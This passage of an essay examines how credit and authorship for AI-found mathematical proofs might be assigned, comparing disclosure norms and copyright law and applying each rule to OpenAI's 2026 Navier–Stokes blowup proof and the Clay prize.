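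Acuaviva and Acuaviva worry that giving less credit for AI-assisted work would tempt mathematicians to hide their use of AI. Because AI use is hard to detect, a researcher who discloses it may lose recognition while one who keeps quiet gets full credit. The temptation is greatest early in a career, when one or two theorems can decide who gets a job. Their paper gives no figures on how often researchers hide AI use, and figures would be hard to collect because successful concealment leaves little trace.

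They describe a second incentive that involves no dishonesty. A researcher might avoid using AI on her best ideas for fear of "losing" the result if the model makes the decisive contribution. Important problems would take longer to solve even though an effective tool was available.

One proposal is to judge a theorem by its mathematical merits, however its authors found it, while requiring them to be open about the process. This works well for deciding whether to publish a result, since a proof is just as useful to readers if a model found it, but less well for deciding whom to hire. A department that hires someone for proving a hard theorem wants to know whether she can prove another. If she got the first proof from a model with one prompt, it is little evidence that she can, though her ability to choose the problem and check the answer may be better evidence.

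Hadari and Koberda make a related point, drawing on the mathematician Daniel Litt, who has argued that institutions long treated mathematical writing as a sign of both progress and expertise. With AI, a correct new paper is still progress, but it no longer shows that its author is an expert.

The worry about concealment counts against some versions of human-only credit but supports others. If mathematicians gave a model all the credit for any proof it found, anyone who honestly disclosed using the model would lose credit for the result. People would lose less by being honest under a rule that let the human remain the listed author after a full disclosure, as the Acuavivas did. But no rule can stop a hiring committee from privately discounting a paper after reading that a model found the proof.

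A disclosure can also be honest but not very informative. In late September a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. He came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the bottom said that the author had prepared the paper with the help of AI, which could have meant anything from light editing to a model writing the whole paper. He did not feel deceived, but he could not tell what the author had done.

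Hadari and Koberda then imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and the other generated entirely by AI, and ask why the difference should matter. They answer that readers used to take a paper as evidence that its author had engaged closely with the mathematics, and AI has undermined that assumption. A general statement that the author used AI is therefore not enough, because readers need to know who or what had the main idea and whether any human understood the whole argument before publication.

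Companies could also disclose more. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs in its October release, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts at those problems. For the other proofs, readers had little way to judge how much the people who wrote the prompts had contributed.

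## Whether the copyright rule supports human-only credit

Copyright law is a reasonable model for mathematicians who want to list only humans as authors. But it gives them no reason to deny that an AI system found a proof, and it counts against crediting the proof to a human who did not find it. Copyright has come up several times in the debate over the *Leiden Declaration*, but people disagree about which side it helps.

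### Who has compared copyright with credit

Marco Blei, a lawyer in Milan, has come closest to citing copyright law in the declaration's favor. In McDermott's *When mathematicians push back* (2026), Blei wrote that the declaration's position on human authorship has a "striking statutory echo" in Italy. Since October 2025, Italian copyright law has explicitly required a protected work to come from human intellectual work, even if the author used AI tools. Blei thinks mathematicians and legislators reached the same conclusion independently. That would be some evidence for the conclusion if they had been answering the same question, but the Italian parliament was deciding which works to protect, and the declaration concerns who deserves credit for theorems.

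A reader who commented on Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris's newsletter, drew the opposite lesson. The commenter argued that the Office refuses to protect what an AI system writes because copyright is meant for human work, and that this doesn't imply the system isn't an author. The comment continues, "Authorship can exist with or without copyright, with or without legal implications." On this view, whether an AI system is an author is a matter of fact, like whether a robot can fall. The word "fall" is older than robots, but no one had to decide whether it applied to them.

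The D.C. Circuit held in Stephen Thaler's case that a machine cannot be an "author" under the Copyright Act. But the statute doesn't control what the word means elsewhere, including in mathematics. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for the purpose of import duties, but botanists still classify them as fruit.

The monkey selfie came up in discussions of academic authorship well before the declaration. The Korean legal scholar Ju Yoen Lee (2023) discussed the monkey's case and Thaler's picture in *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?* Lee concluded that journals could list an AI system as an author even if copyright law does not recognize it as one, because naming a human might be improper if no human wrote the text. In 2019 Springer Nature published a book on lithium-ion batteries under the name Beta Writer, the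 algorithm that wrote it. Lee thought it was right to credit the algorithm, although the book had obvious flaws. But Lee agreed with journals that refused to list the chatbots of 2023 as authors, because those chatbots could not take responsibility for what they wrote.

Copyright has already had a small influence on who can be listed as an author. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which holds that AI tools cannot be authors. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes COPE's reasons in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The main one is that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, but COPE adds that they cannot "manage copyright and license agreements". The copyright reason is weak because if a model wrote the whole manuscript, there may be no copyright to manage, and if people wrote part of it, they can sign the forms.

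### The argument and its premises

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument from copyright law, or from the monkey selfie, to human-only credit for theorems. The version below is therefore a reconstruction and not any particular person's position:

1. Copyright law reserves authorship for humans.
2. The law's reasons for doing this apply equally to credit for mathematical results.
3. Mathematicians should therefore reserve credit for humans.

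The claim about the law is true only in a limited sense. In the United States, a human has to create a work before anyone can own a copyright in it, though the law may then treat the human's employer as the author. Many other countries have a similar rule. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) cites a 2024 questionnaire in which European Union governments broadly agreed that copyright requires significant human involvement. But these rules allow for works that have no author.

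The claim that the law's reasons also apply to credit is harder to defend. Many of the D.C. Circuit's reasons came from the wording of the Copyright Act, which has no bearing on theorems. The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi offers the best support for the claim in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* (2026), arguing that copyright law treats an author as someone who can answer for a work. Such a person must act intentionally, control the result and express something to others.

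Moruzzi gives the example of the artist Andy Goldsworthy, who covered a gallery wall with wet red clay and let it crack as it dried, much as a lakebed does. Goldsworthy is an author because he planned the result and can explain why he chose that clay and an indoor wall, whereas only weather and soil produced the lakebed's cracks, so they have no author. On Moruzzi's account, "human" in the law is a proxy for the capacities that Goldsworthy used, and nobody has shown that current AI systems have them.

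This is a plausible reason for requiring listed authors to be human, since they also have to answer for their work. It is a weaker reason for limiting credit for discoveries to humans. Moruzzi limits the argument to copyright and warns against extending it to patents, because copyright protects expression and patents protect technical solutions. A proof is a solution to a problem, so it is more like an invention than a picture.

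If "human" is only a proxy for certain capacities, a future AI system with those capacities would qualify, so anyone who wants credit to stay with humans permanently needs a different argument. It is unclear whether judges treat the word as a proxy. Judge Orrick had to assume that the macaque Naruto had pressed the shutter on purpose, but he still ruled that Naruto was not an author.

So Yeon Kim of UC Berkeley defends human authorship on another basis, the philosopher John Locke's account of authors' rights, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026). Locke thought that people acquire property by mixing their labor with things. This argument would apply to theorems fairly easily, because mathematicians respect work that took years. But only people who had done the work would benefit, so someone who typed one prompt could claim very little. The argument also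 fits US law imperfectly, since the Supreme Court has held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

Mathematicians who want to keep AI systems off author lists don't need copyright law to justify doing so. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its text. Whether or not they are right about ChatGPT's mind, their argument doesn't depend on copyright law. It concerns what an author needs to vouch for a text, and finding a proof may require less.

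### Expression and discovery

The human-authorship requirement applies to expression. Theorems cannot be copyrighted even when humans prove them, so the requirement has never determined who discovered anything. If mathematicians gave credit only for what copyright protects, Andrew Wiles would get credit for the wording of his papers but not for proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

Copyright law also treats different people as authors than researchers would. *Sharing Research Data and Intellectual Property Law* calls the copyright concept of authorship "much more constrained" than the scientific one. On a research team, only the people who wrote the words, drew the figures or created other original expression are authors under copyright law. Those who designed the experiment or collected the data may not be. If copyright is an unreliable guide to credit when everyone involved is human, there is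 little reason to rely on it when one contributor is an AI system.

### Work that nobody owns

When no human created a work, US law doesn't give the copyright to the nearest person. The Illusion of More, a blog that supports strong copyright, imagines an apple whose skin happens to show a picture of the orchard where it grew. The farmer owns the apple and may sell it or print the picture on T-shirts, but he has no copyright in the picture.

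The equivalent rule in mathematics would leave some theorems without a human discoverer. Anyone could use them, and the record would show that a model had found them. That would conflict with the broadest reading of the declaration's authorship clause, under which a human must get the credit for every proof. Timothy Gowers's view that no human should get credit for solving the unit distance problem is closer to the copyright rule.

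The monkey selfie is weak authority for this comparison. Troutman, a law firm, calls the monkey ruling "the legal cornerstone" for deciding who owns AI-generated work in a podcast summary, but acknowledges there that whether David Slater owns the photograph "remains unanswered". The courts also declined to decide whether Thaler could be the author of his machine's picture, because he had waived that argument. Jason Allen's case is a better example. He wrote hundreds of prompts for a Midjourney image, and the Copyright Office still refused to register it as his, though his lawsuit could change that.

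A Chinese court has addressed credit more directly. In a 2018 case, the law firm Feilin sued the technology company Baidu over a report it had prepared with a legal database. Baidu argued that the database had generated the report automatically. The Beijing Internet Court found that Feilin's employees had written it with the database's help, so the firm had a copyright. According to Lee, the court added that if a system generates something by itself, neither its developer nor its user should appear as the author, and a label should state that the system generated it. The remark did not decide the case, and it has no force in the United States. But it shows that a court can deny authorship to a machine without naming a human in its place.

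Korean law goes further and makes some false attributions a crime. Lee writes that publishing an article under the name of someone who did not write it violates the Korean Copyright Act. It is less clear whether this covers AI-written text, because the act defines a work as an expression of human thoughts or feelings.

Fortnow's examples show that researchers' intuitions about credit do not always match copyright law. He imagines a professor who writes a paper by email with a student and then learns that the student was mostly pasting the professor's messages into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow would remove the student's name, but he thinks it "would feel strange" for the professor to publish as the sole author. Copyright law would not treat the student as an author either, since relaying messages creates no expression. It would also not give the professor copyright in the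 half of the text that ChatGPT wrote.

But Fortnow also thinks a researcher who solves an open problem with one prompt to a publicly available model could be the paper's author, provided she disclosed what the model did. He reasons that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it. If someone built an AI mathematician that worked without prompts, Fortnow would name the builder as the author. Copyright law is stricter in both cases. One prompt does not make a user the author of the output, and Thaler has no copyright even though he built and ran his machine.

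Fortnow's rule makes sense if it determines only who is listed as an author and answers for the paper. It would be odd as a rule about who found the proof, because the discoverer would be the company if it ran its model the day before release, but a customer if she ran the same model the day after, even though the model would have done the same work both times.

### A machine can make what it cannot own

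The Copyright Office refused Thaler's application because it accepted that his machine had made the picture. If it had denied the machine's role, it would have had to ask which human made the picture.

The Wikimedia Foundation reasoned similarly about the monkey selfie. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Wikimedia and the technology blog Techdirt held that the monkey took the picture and so created it. Wikimedia's argument that Slater had no copyright depended on this claim.

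Copyright law therefore does not show that an AI system cannot discover a theorem, since a copyright claim is refused because a machine is found to have made the work. The mathematical equivalent is a paper that lists only the people who wrote it and states that a model found the proof, as Alon and colleagues' paper on the unit distance result does.

Harris made a different comparison in a comment on his newsletter. He had taken a train from New York to the mathematics congress in Philadelphia, and nobody had suggested that he pay his fare directly to the train, although "the train did most of the work". He is right that people can benefit from a machine without paying it. But he paid the company that ran the train rather than keeping the fare, and if anyone had asked how he got to Philadelphia, he would have said that he took the train.

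### Rewards and records

One of copyright's main purposes is to encourage people to create, and machines need no encouragement. The Illusion of More adds that encouraging people to invent machines that write is a job for patent law, not copyright. Moruzzi argues more generally that rights and duties work only if they are given to someone whose behavior they can influence.

This reason does apply to the rewards that come with mathematical credit. A model does not need a salary or a grant, and winning a Fields Medal would not make it try harder. Harris suspects, without offering evidence, that OpenAI hopes one of its models will win the medal or something like it. If he is right, prize committees could reasonably refuse on the ground that prizes exist to encourage people.

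Credit also records where a result came from, which is useful even if the source cannot benefit from being credited. If mathematicians notice that a particular model often misuses a theorem about infinite sums, they will want to recheck every proof that model produced, which will be difficult if the papers name only humans. Horse racing keeps rewards and records separate. The prize money goes to people, because a horse has no use for it, but the record books still name the winning horse.

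A record of origin must also cover the human's work. Hadari and Koberda warn against assuming that nobody has thought hard about an AI-generated paper, because a person may have studied the result deeply and explained its significance. A reader told only that a model wrote the proof would not know this.

Copyright is also a poor model for responsibility. The main duty Moruzzi identifies in copyright law is not to copy other people's work. Journals expect authors to answer for the truth of their claims, but a mathematician has the same copyright in her paper whether its proof is correct or false.

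### Employers, ghostwriters and paper mills

A copyright can belong to someone who contributed nothing creative. An employer can get one under the work-made-for-hire rule, and anyone can buy one from its owner. A commenter on Bill Gasarch's Computational Complexity post about odd cases of authorship wrote that "authorship is a form of contract, not process documentation". This fairly describes much of copyright law, but people also want to know who did the work. *Resolving authorship disputes by mediation and arbitration* gives the example of Bill Finger, who wrote many of the stories that defined Batman but received no credit until after his death. Comics readers still cared who had created the character.

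Researchers treat buying credit as misconduct. The Association for Computing Machinery's rules, which Harris quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship*, list purchased authorship as a clear violation. Some people buy it anyway from paper mills, businesses that sell research papers or places on their author lists. Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article? $800, according to paper mills* reports on a study of more than 18,000 advertisements from seven paper mills. The median price for the lead author's place on an article was \$788, and prices ranged from \$57 to \$5,631.

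Paper mills are best known for fake research. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns that they could soon sell correct mathematics. An AI system would generate important questions in bulk, and other systems would try to answer them and write up the successes. The mill could formalize the proofs to filter out mistakes and sell the papers to mathematicians.

Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible within a few years, and they could not suggest how a journal would detect it. A buyer could rewrite the paper to evade an AI detector. Asking for a talk might not help either, since an honest speaker may also be nervous or new to the topic. The theorems would be true, but what Dolores-Cuenca calls "fraudulent credit" would still distort hiring, promotion and grants.

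Giovanni Mongardi raised a harder problem in a reply that theHigherGeometer quoted on Mathstodon. Everyone condemns "buying a finished paper from an external party", even if the buyer then rewrites the paper and learns what it contains. Some people accept giving a known question to a language model, understanding its answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to distinguish the two practices, so nobody could claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves theorems.

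Copyright law cannot settle who should get credit, because it favors the behavior that mathematicians consider worse. A person can own the text of a paper by paying a human ghostwriter and getting a written transfer of the copyright, but not by printing a model's answer unchanged. A research community that adopted the copyright rule would therefore need a separate rule against buying papers.

Mongardi is right about people who conceal what they did, but his conclusion is too strong for people who disclose it. Suppose a mathematician writes on the first page of her paper that she bought the proof from a company and spent six months learning it. She has not deceived anyone. Readers may thank her for the explanation, but they will not say that she found the proof. A mathematician who discloses that a model produced her proof from one prompt is in the same position. She can be listed as the author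 of the explanation without being the discoverer of the proof.

Mongardi's comparison is a serious objection to crediting a human for every proof. Under that rule, someone could use a chatbot to get the same undeserved credit that a paper mill's customers pay for.

### Reserving a title by convention

The best defense of the copyright comparison is that the law shows how a community can reserve a title for humans without saying anything false. Moruzzi describes authorship as a status that institutions confer, along with certain rights and duties. The Copyright Act explicitly treats authorship this way for employers. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) notes that an employer is only "considered the author" of an employee's work, which does not imply that the employer wrote it.

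Journals could reserve the title of author for humans without denying that a model found the proof, just as the Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's picture without denying that his machine made it. Harris could use this defense even if every argument about machines' intentions failed, because he already regards human authorship as a choice.

The defense works only if readers know the convention. A commenter on Computational Complexity recalled a paper on the origin of the chemical elements by the physicists Ralph Alpher and George Gamow. Gamow added his friend Hans Bethe as an author so the names would sound like the Greek letters alpha, beta and gamma. According to the commenter, Alpher hated this because everyone assumed the famous Bethe had done all the work. A list of human names on an AI-generated proof could mislead people in the same way unless the paper describes what the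 model did.

Copyright law shows that mathematicians may reserve the title of author for humans, but not that they should. The same law also treats companies as authors under its work-made-for-hire rule. Someone who wanted mathematics to follow copyright closely could therefore argue that OpenAI was right to list only itself as author of its unit distance manuscript, although the ACM would not allow this. The comparison is inexact because the rule requires human employees to have written the text, and a model produced much of the original argument.

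### Disclosing and subtracting

Under a Copyright Office rule described in The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026), people who refine AI-generated work must limit their claim to their own contribution. Mathematicians could usefully borrow this rule. A paper could state that a model found the main construction and that the authors corrected one lemma and simplified the final estimate.

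The mathematician Qi Guo of Renmin University proposes a more demanding subtraction in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), removing from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The rest is the human contribution, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

Suppose a mathematician turns a question about tilings into one about networks, spends a month proving a routine lemma, and has a model finish the proof. If she subtracted only what the model did, she would keep credit for both the new formulation and the lemma. Guo would also subtract the lemma if standard tools could have proved it. Copyright law divides the same kinds of work differently again:

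| Contribution | Under copyright law | Under Guo's method |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses an important problem | No protection, because the choice is an idea | Credit |
| A person writes a routine argument that AI tools could reproduce | Protection for any original wording | No credit |
| A model writes part of the text | The applicant must exclude it | No credit for a person if standard tools can reproduce it |
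| A person takes responsibility for the proof | No effect | Credit |

Guo's method has a practical advantage over the Office's because it gives authors less reason to hide their use of AI. An artist who hides her use of AI from the Office may get a broader registration than she deserves, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva feared that mathematicians would have a similar reason for secrecy. Guo would judge every paper against what AI tools can do, whether or not its author admits to using them, so an author would gain nothing by hiding the use of a standard tool. Guo would also count a clear account of failed attempts and tool use slightly in the author's favor.

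But the method is harsh on people who work without AI. A doctoral student who spends a year proving something by hand could lose all the credit because a new model came out the week before she submitted. Journals could more fairly judge her work against the tools available when she did it, but they would then have to find out when she did it. Referees would also find it hard to say what a tool could have done. A model may solve a problem easily once someone has described it the right way, and the description may have been the difficult part. Guo would credit the person for the description, but a referee who sees only the finished paper may not notice how much it mattered.

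Guo also compares AI to a train, and the comparison is more useful than Harris's because it identifies what the passenger contributes. A high-speed train can carry a mathematician a long way with little effort, but somebody still has to decide where to go and why the destination matters, and the passenger can take credit for choosing well. This argument will become less persuasive if AI systems also become good at choosing problems, which Dolores-Cuenca's paper mill would require.

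Both kinds of subtraction work better when authors give details. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. The essay's own disclosure names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what it did, such as searching for legal precedents, helping with the bibliography and supplying words the author could remember only by their definitions. It also states that a human wrote all the text. Guo also wants authors to list the functions AI performed, but would normally leave the product's name to a separate technical record. Naming the model publicly seems better, since readers may later learn that it has a particular weakness.

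Even an honest author may be unable to disclose everything. Florian Koempel of Queen Mary University of London has studied this problem in music, where he treats attribution as separate from copyright protection and more difficult. Songwriters, publishers, AI companies and streaming platforms each have some of the relevant information, but "nobody necessarily holds all the information", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Koempel on AI, Authorship and Attribution* (2026). Mathematicians have the same difficulty, because even an author who publishes her prompts cannot inspect the model's training data.

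Copyright law also offers a good model for crediting people who explain AI-generated proofs. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, stresses that the D.C. Circuit's decision does not prevent copyright in works that people make with AI assistance. If a mathematician explains a model's proof in her own words, she has a copyright in the explanation, although nobody owns the proof, and she can be listed as the explanation's author on the same basis. If she publishes the model's text with a few changes, her copyright covers at most those changes, and colleagues should likewise give her little credit for the writing.

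Mathematicians need not follow copyright law when judging the quality of an explanation. The law protects a confusing explanation as much as a clear one, but they can give much more credit to someone who makes a difficult proof easy to understand.

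## The Navier–Stokes proof under each rule

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and listed only itself as the author. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Two mathematicians in Spain had developed a closely related strategy by hand, and two other researchers had used AI to extend it.

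### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and $f$ any outside force. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement, which lets a solver prove any one of four alternatives. In (A) and (B), the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts. In (C) and (D), it breaks down for some starting flow and some smooth force.

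OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves (C) and (D). The hard part is keeping the force $f$ smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and define $f$ as whatever force the equations require, but that force will usually become infinite too.

The proof uses a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin as it shrinks. If $\tau$ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the vortex shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$, its length shrinks like $\tau^{1/2-h}$, and its speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, where $h$ is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the vortex behaves like

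$$\tau^{3/2-h}\cdot\tau^{-1-2h}=\tau^{1/2-3h},$$

which tends to zero even though the speed becomes infinite. The fluid in a ring around the vortex would still need an infinite force. The proof adds oscillating pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part. The force that remains is smooth.

### From pencil and paper to 10,000 agents

Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced the earlier strategy in a 2021 dissertation that Diego Córdoba supervised, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He and Córdoba combine infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up alone, into a flow that does. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

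Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By August 22, 2026, they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations. Buckmaster announced it late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the earlier work.

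OpenAI began work on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company explains that staff gave Fefferman's alternatives to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours proving blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to combine the most useful insights from different groups, and included them in new prompts. The agents finished on September 5, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

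In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. They had not released the numerical part when *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) appeared that month, so outsiders could not yet check the whole proof. The paper describes the version with a force as less interesting and probably much easier. A complete proof without a force would show that alternative (A) is false. OpenAI's proof did not show this, because it included a force and (A) concerns only fluids without one.

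### The dispute over influence

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. He has not accused OpenAI of using them, but he asked whether it had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also wrote that "we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts, but that does not answer Buckmaster's question about training.

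An anonymous Belgian mathematician distinguishes three possibilities in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). If OpenAI used confidential drafts, it seriously breached scientific confidentiality. If it merely learned from a rumor that a neglected approach was promising, the problem is fairness, since a company can assign thousands of agents to an approach as soon as it hears that someone is close. If it found the method independently, it did nothing wrong. The mathematician concludes that the public evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened.

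OpenAI acknowledges that the rumor prompted its effort, but it is less clear that the rumor revealed a method. Two of Fefferman's four alternatives allow an outside force, so a team that tried all four would have tried a force even without a tip. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have learned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy from published papers. TNW lists the facts that would help settle this, including whether the pair's data was eligible for training and what the agents' logs contain.

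### What it means to list only the company

The Belgian mathematician objects that with "OpenAI" as the only author, readers cannot tell where the strategy came from or what the staff and the agents each contributed. Readers cannot learn this from the manuscript's references either. The history section of the September 8 version cites earlier work by Buckmaster and others but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society said in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper did cite them, along with their collaborator Fan Zheng, so it may have used a different version.

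Under copyright law, OpenAI could be correctly named as the author of part of the manuscript. If employees wrote some of it as part of their jobs, OpenAI is the legal author of what they wrote, but sentences whose wording the agents determined have no legal author. The announcement attributes the proof to an internal system but does not explain who worded the manuscript. The theorem itself has no copyright, and the Lean file probably has little or none because GPT-6 Astra produced it.

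Other mathematicians could therefore rework the argument without OpenAI's permission. Two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai did so in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They simplified the vortex and the pulses, and credit OpenAI with two of the ideas they use.

A patent examiner would ask who conceived the complete solution, and if OpenAI's account is accurate, no human did. Staff chose the problem, encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed ideas between them, but those ideas came from the agents. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. This answer could change if, for example, the agents' logs contained an employee's suggestion to use the pulses. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a strategy but no way to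 keep the force smooth, and patent law lets later inventors build on published ideas without giving the people who published them a share in the invention.

The ACM's criteria rule out a company as an author, and Bubeck's statement makes it hard to see which employees contributed enough to qualify. Those employees also could not rely on the Lean check alone to vouch for the written argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript for which the Lean file proves a weaker statement. The theorem is still proved, since Lean checked a complete argument for it, but they would have to check the manuscript's estimate separately.

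The *Leiden Declaration*'s authorship clause also counts against listing a company alone. OpenAI could satisfy the narrowest reading by naming the people who prepared the manuscript and stating that the agents found the proof. The broadest reading requires crediting a human for the proof itself, but the clause gives no method for choosing that person.

The economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did* that a company is responsible for whatever its AI does. If OpenAI misused the pair's work, he would blame the company and its chief executive, not the model. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't determine who made the discovery.

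### Reporting what the agents did

Under a rule that records who or what did each part, crediting "OpenAI" would be too vague, though not false. The day after the announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians borrow a standard from experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents to get a result would have to publish, along with the proof, a detailed account of how they got it. For Navier–Stokes, Woit wants OpenAI to disclose which agents and training data it used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when.

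Woit argues that such accounts would let other mathematicians adopt the methods and would help resolve priority disputes. They would also let journals treat a result from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that took original human work.

One commenter replied that nobody expects a human to explain an idea that came to them while they were taking out the trash, and that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Another noted that outsiders cannot repeat the run without the model. Woit answered that the aim was for mathematicians to understand how these tools get their results, not to make the results reproducible. His reply answers the first objection well, because a company can report its prompts and dates even if it cannot explain where an idea came from. Enforcement is still a problem because, as a third commenter pointed out, mathematicians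 have little leverage over AI companies, although journals and prize committees could refuse results that come without an account of how they were produced.

OpenAI has disclosed more about this proof than about many others, including how many agents it used, how long they ran and how staff redirected them. It also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. But OpenAI's Bubeck at first told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out not to be true.

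*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), by Buckmaster and his co-authors, is about fluid in porous material and comes closer to what Woit wants. The authors used Claude to identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof, but came up with the ideas for adapting it themselves. Claude and Codex wrote most of the text, kept track of the constants and translated the argument into Lean. A reader can apply any of the rules to the paper fairly easily because the disclosure separates the ideas from the writing.

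The table applies each rule to OpenAI's proof, assuming that the company's account of the run is accurate.

| Rule | Who or what gets the copyright or credit | Does "OpenAI" work as the only author? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the theorem | Nobody | The question does not arise |
| Copyright in the text | OpenAI, for whatever its employees wrote | Only for that part |
| Copyright in the Lean file | Probably nobody | Probably not |
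| Patent-style conception | No human | No, because a company cannot be an inventor |
| ACM criteria | People who contributed substantially and answer for the paper | No |
| Leiden clause | Humans, but it is unclear which | No |
| Record of contributions | The agents for the proof, and each person or group for their own part | No, because it is too vague |

### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide who, if anyone, receives the \$1 million. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which the board adopted in September 2018, sets three conditions. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts, to examine it.

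The rules do not mention AI systems or state whether a company can win. The institute may give the prize to "one person" or divide it among several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests human winners. But the rules make any "person" potentially eligible unless US tax law classes them as an insider of the institute, and that law's definition of an insider can include corporations. Anyone who seeks the prize must also accept certain courts' authority "for itself and its property". A company could therefore argue that it is eligible. An AI system has a much weaker case because US law does not recognize it as a person or let it own money.

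Only the institute can interpret the rules, and its page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* says the institute will not offer further guidance. The institute may never have to answer the question for this proof, because OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

The institute must also consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If so, it may acknowledge the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. Grigori Perelman, who solved another of the seven problems, declined his prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that he objected that the institute had not also honored Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

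In a September post, theHigherGeometer quoted this provision and imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because the institute could not give it to an AI. That would stretch the wording, which allows the institute to include earlier authors in an award but does not describe an award to them alone. The institute could also withhold the prize if it cannot decide whom to credit for a solution.

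The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of September 11 described the problem as "apparently" settled. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute said it would follow its rules when evaluating the proof and assigning credit. It still listed the problem as "Active" on November 23 and had awarded no prize by early December. On December 4, it responded to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds \$1 million* (2026) reports the institute's view that a formal check alone is not enough, because mathematicians must also understand a proof. The same requirement would apply to Navier–Stokes.

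Even if the institute counted OpenAI's own release as a qualifying publication, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. By then the institute may also have to consider Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof. If that proof is complete, it also satisfies alternative (C), since a force of zero is smooth. The institute could then give the prize to named humans without deciding whether a company is eligible, although it would still have to judge how much of the proof was their own work.

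### Which humans deserve the credit

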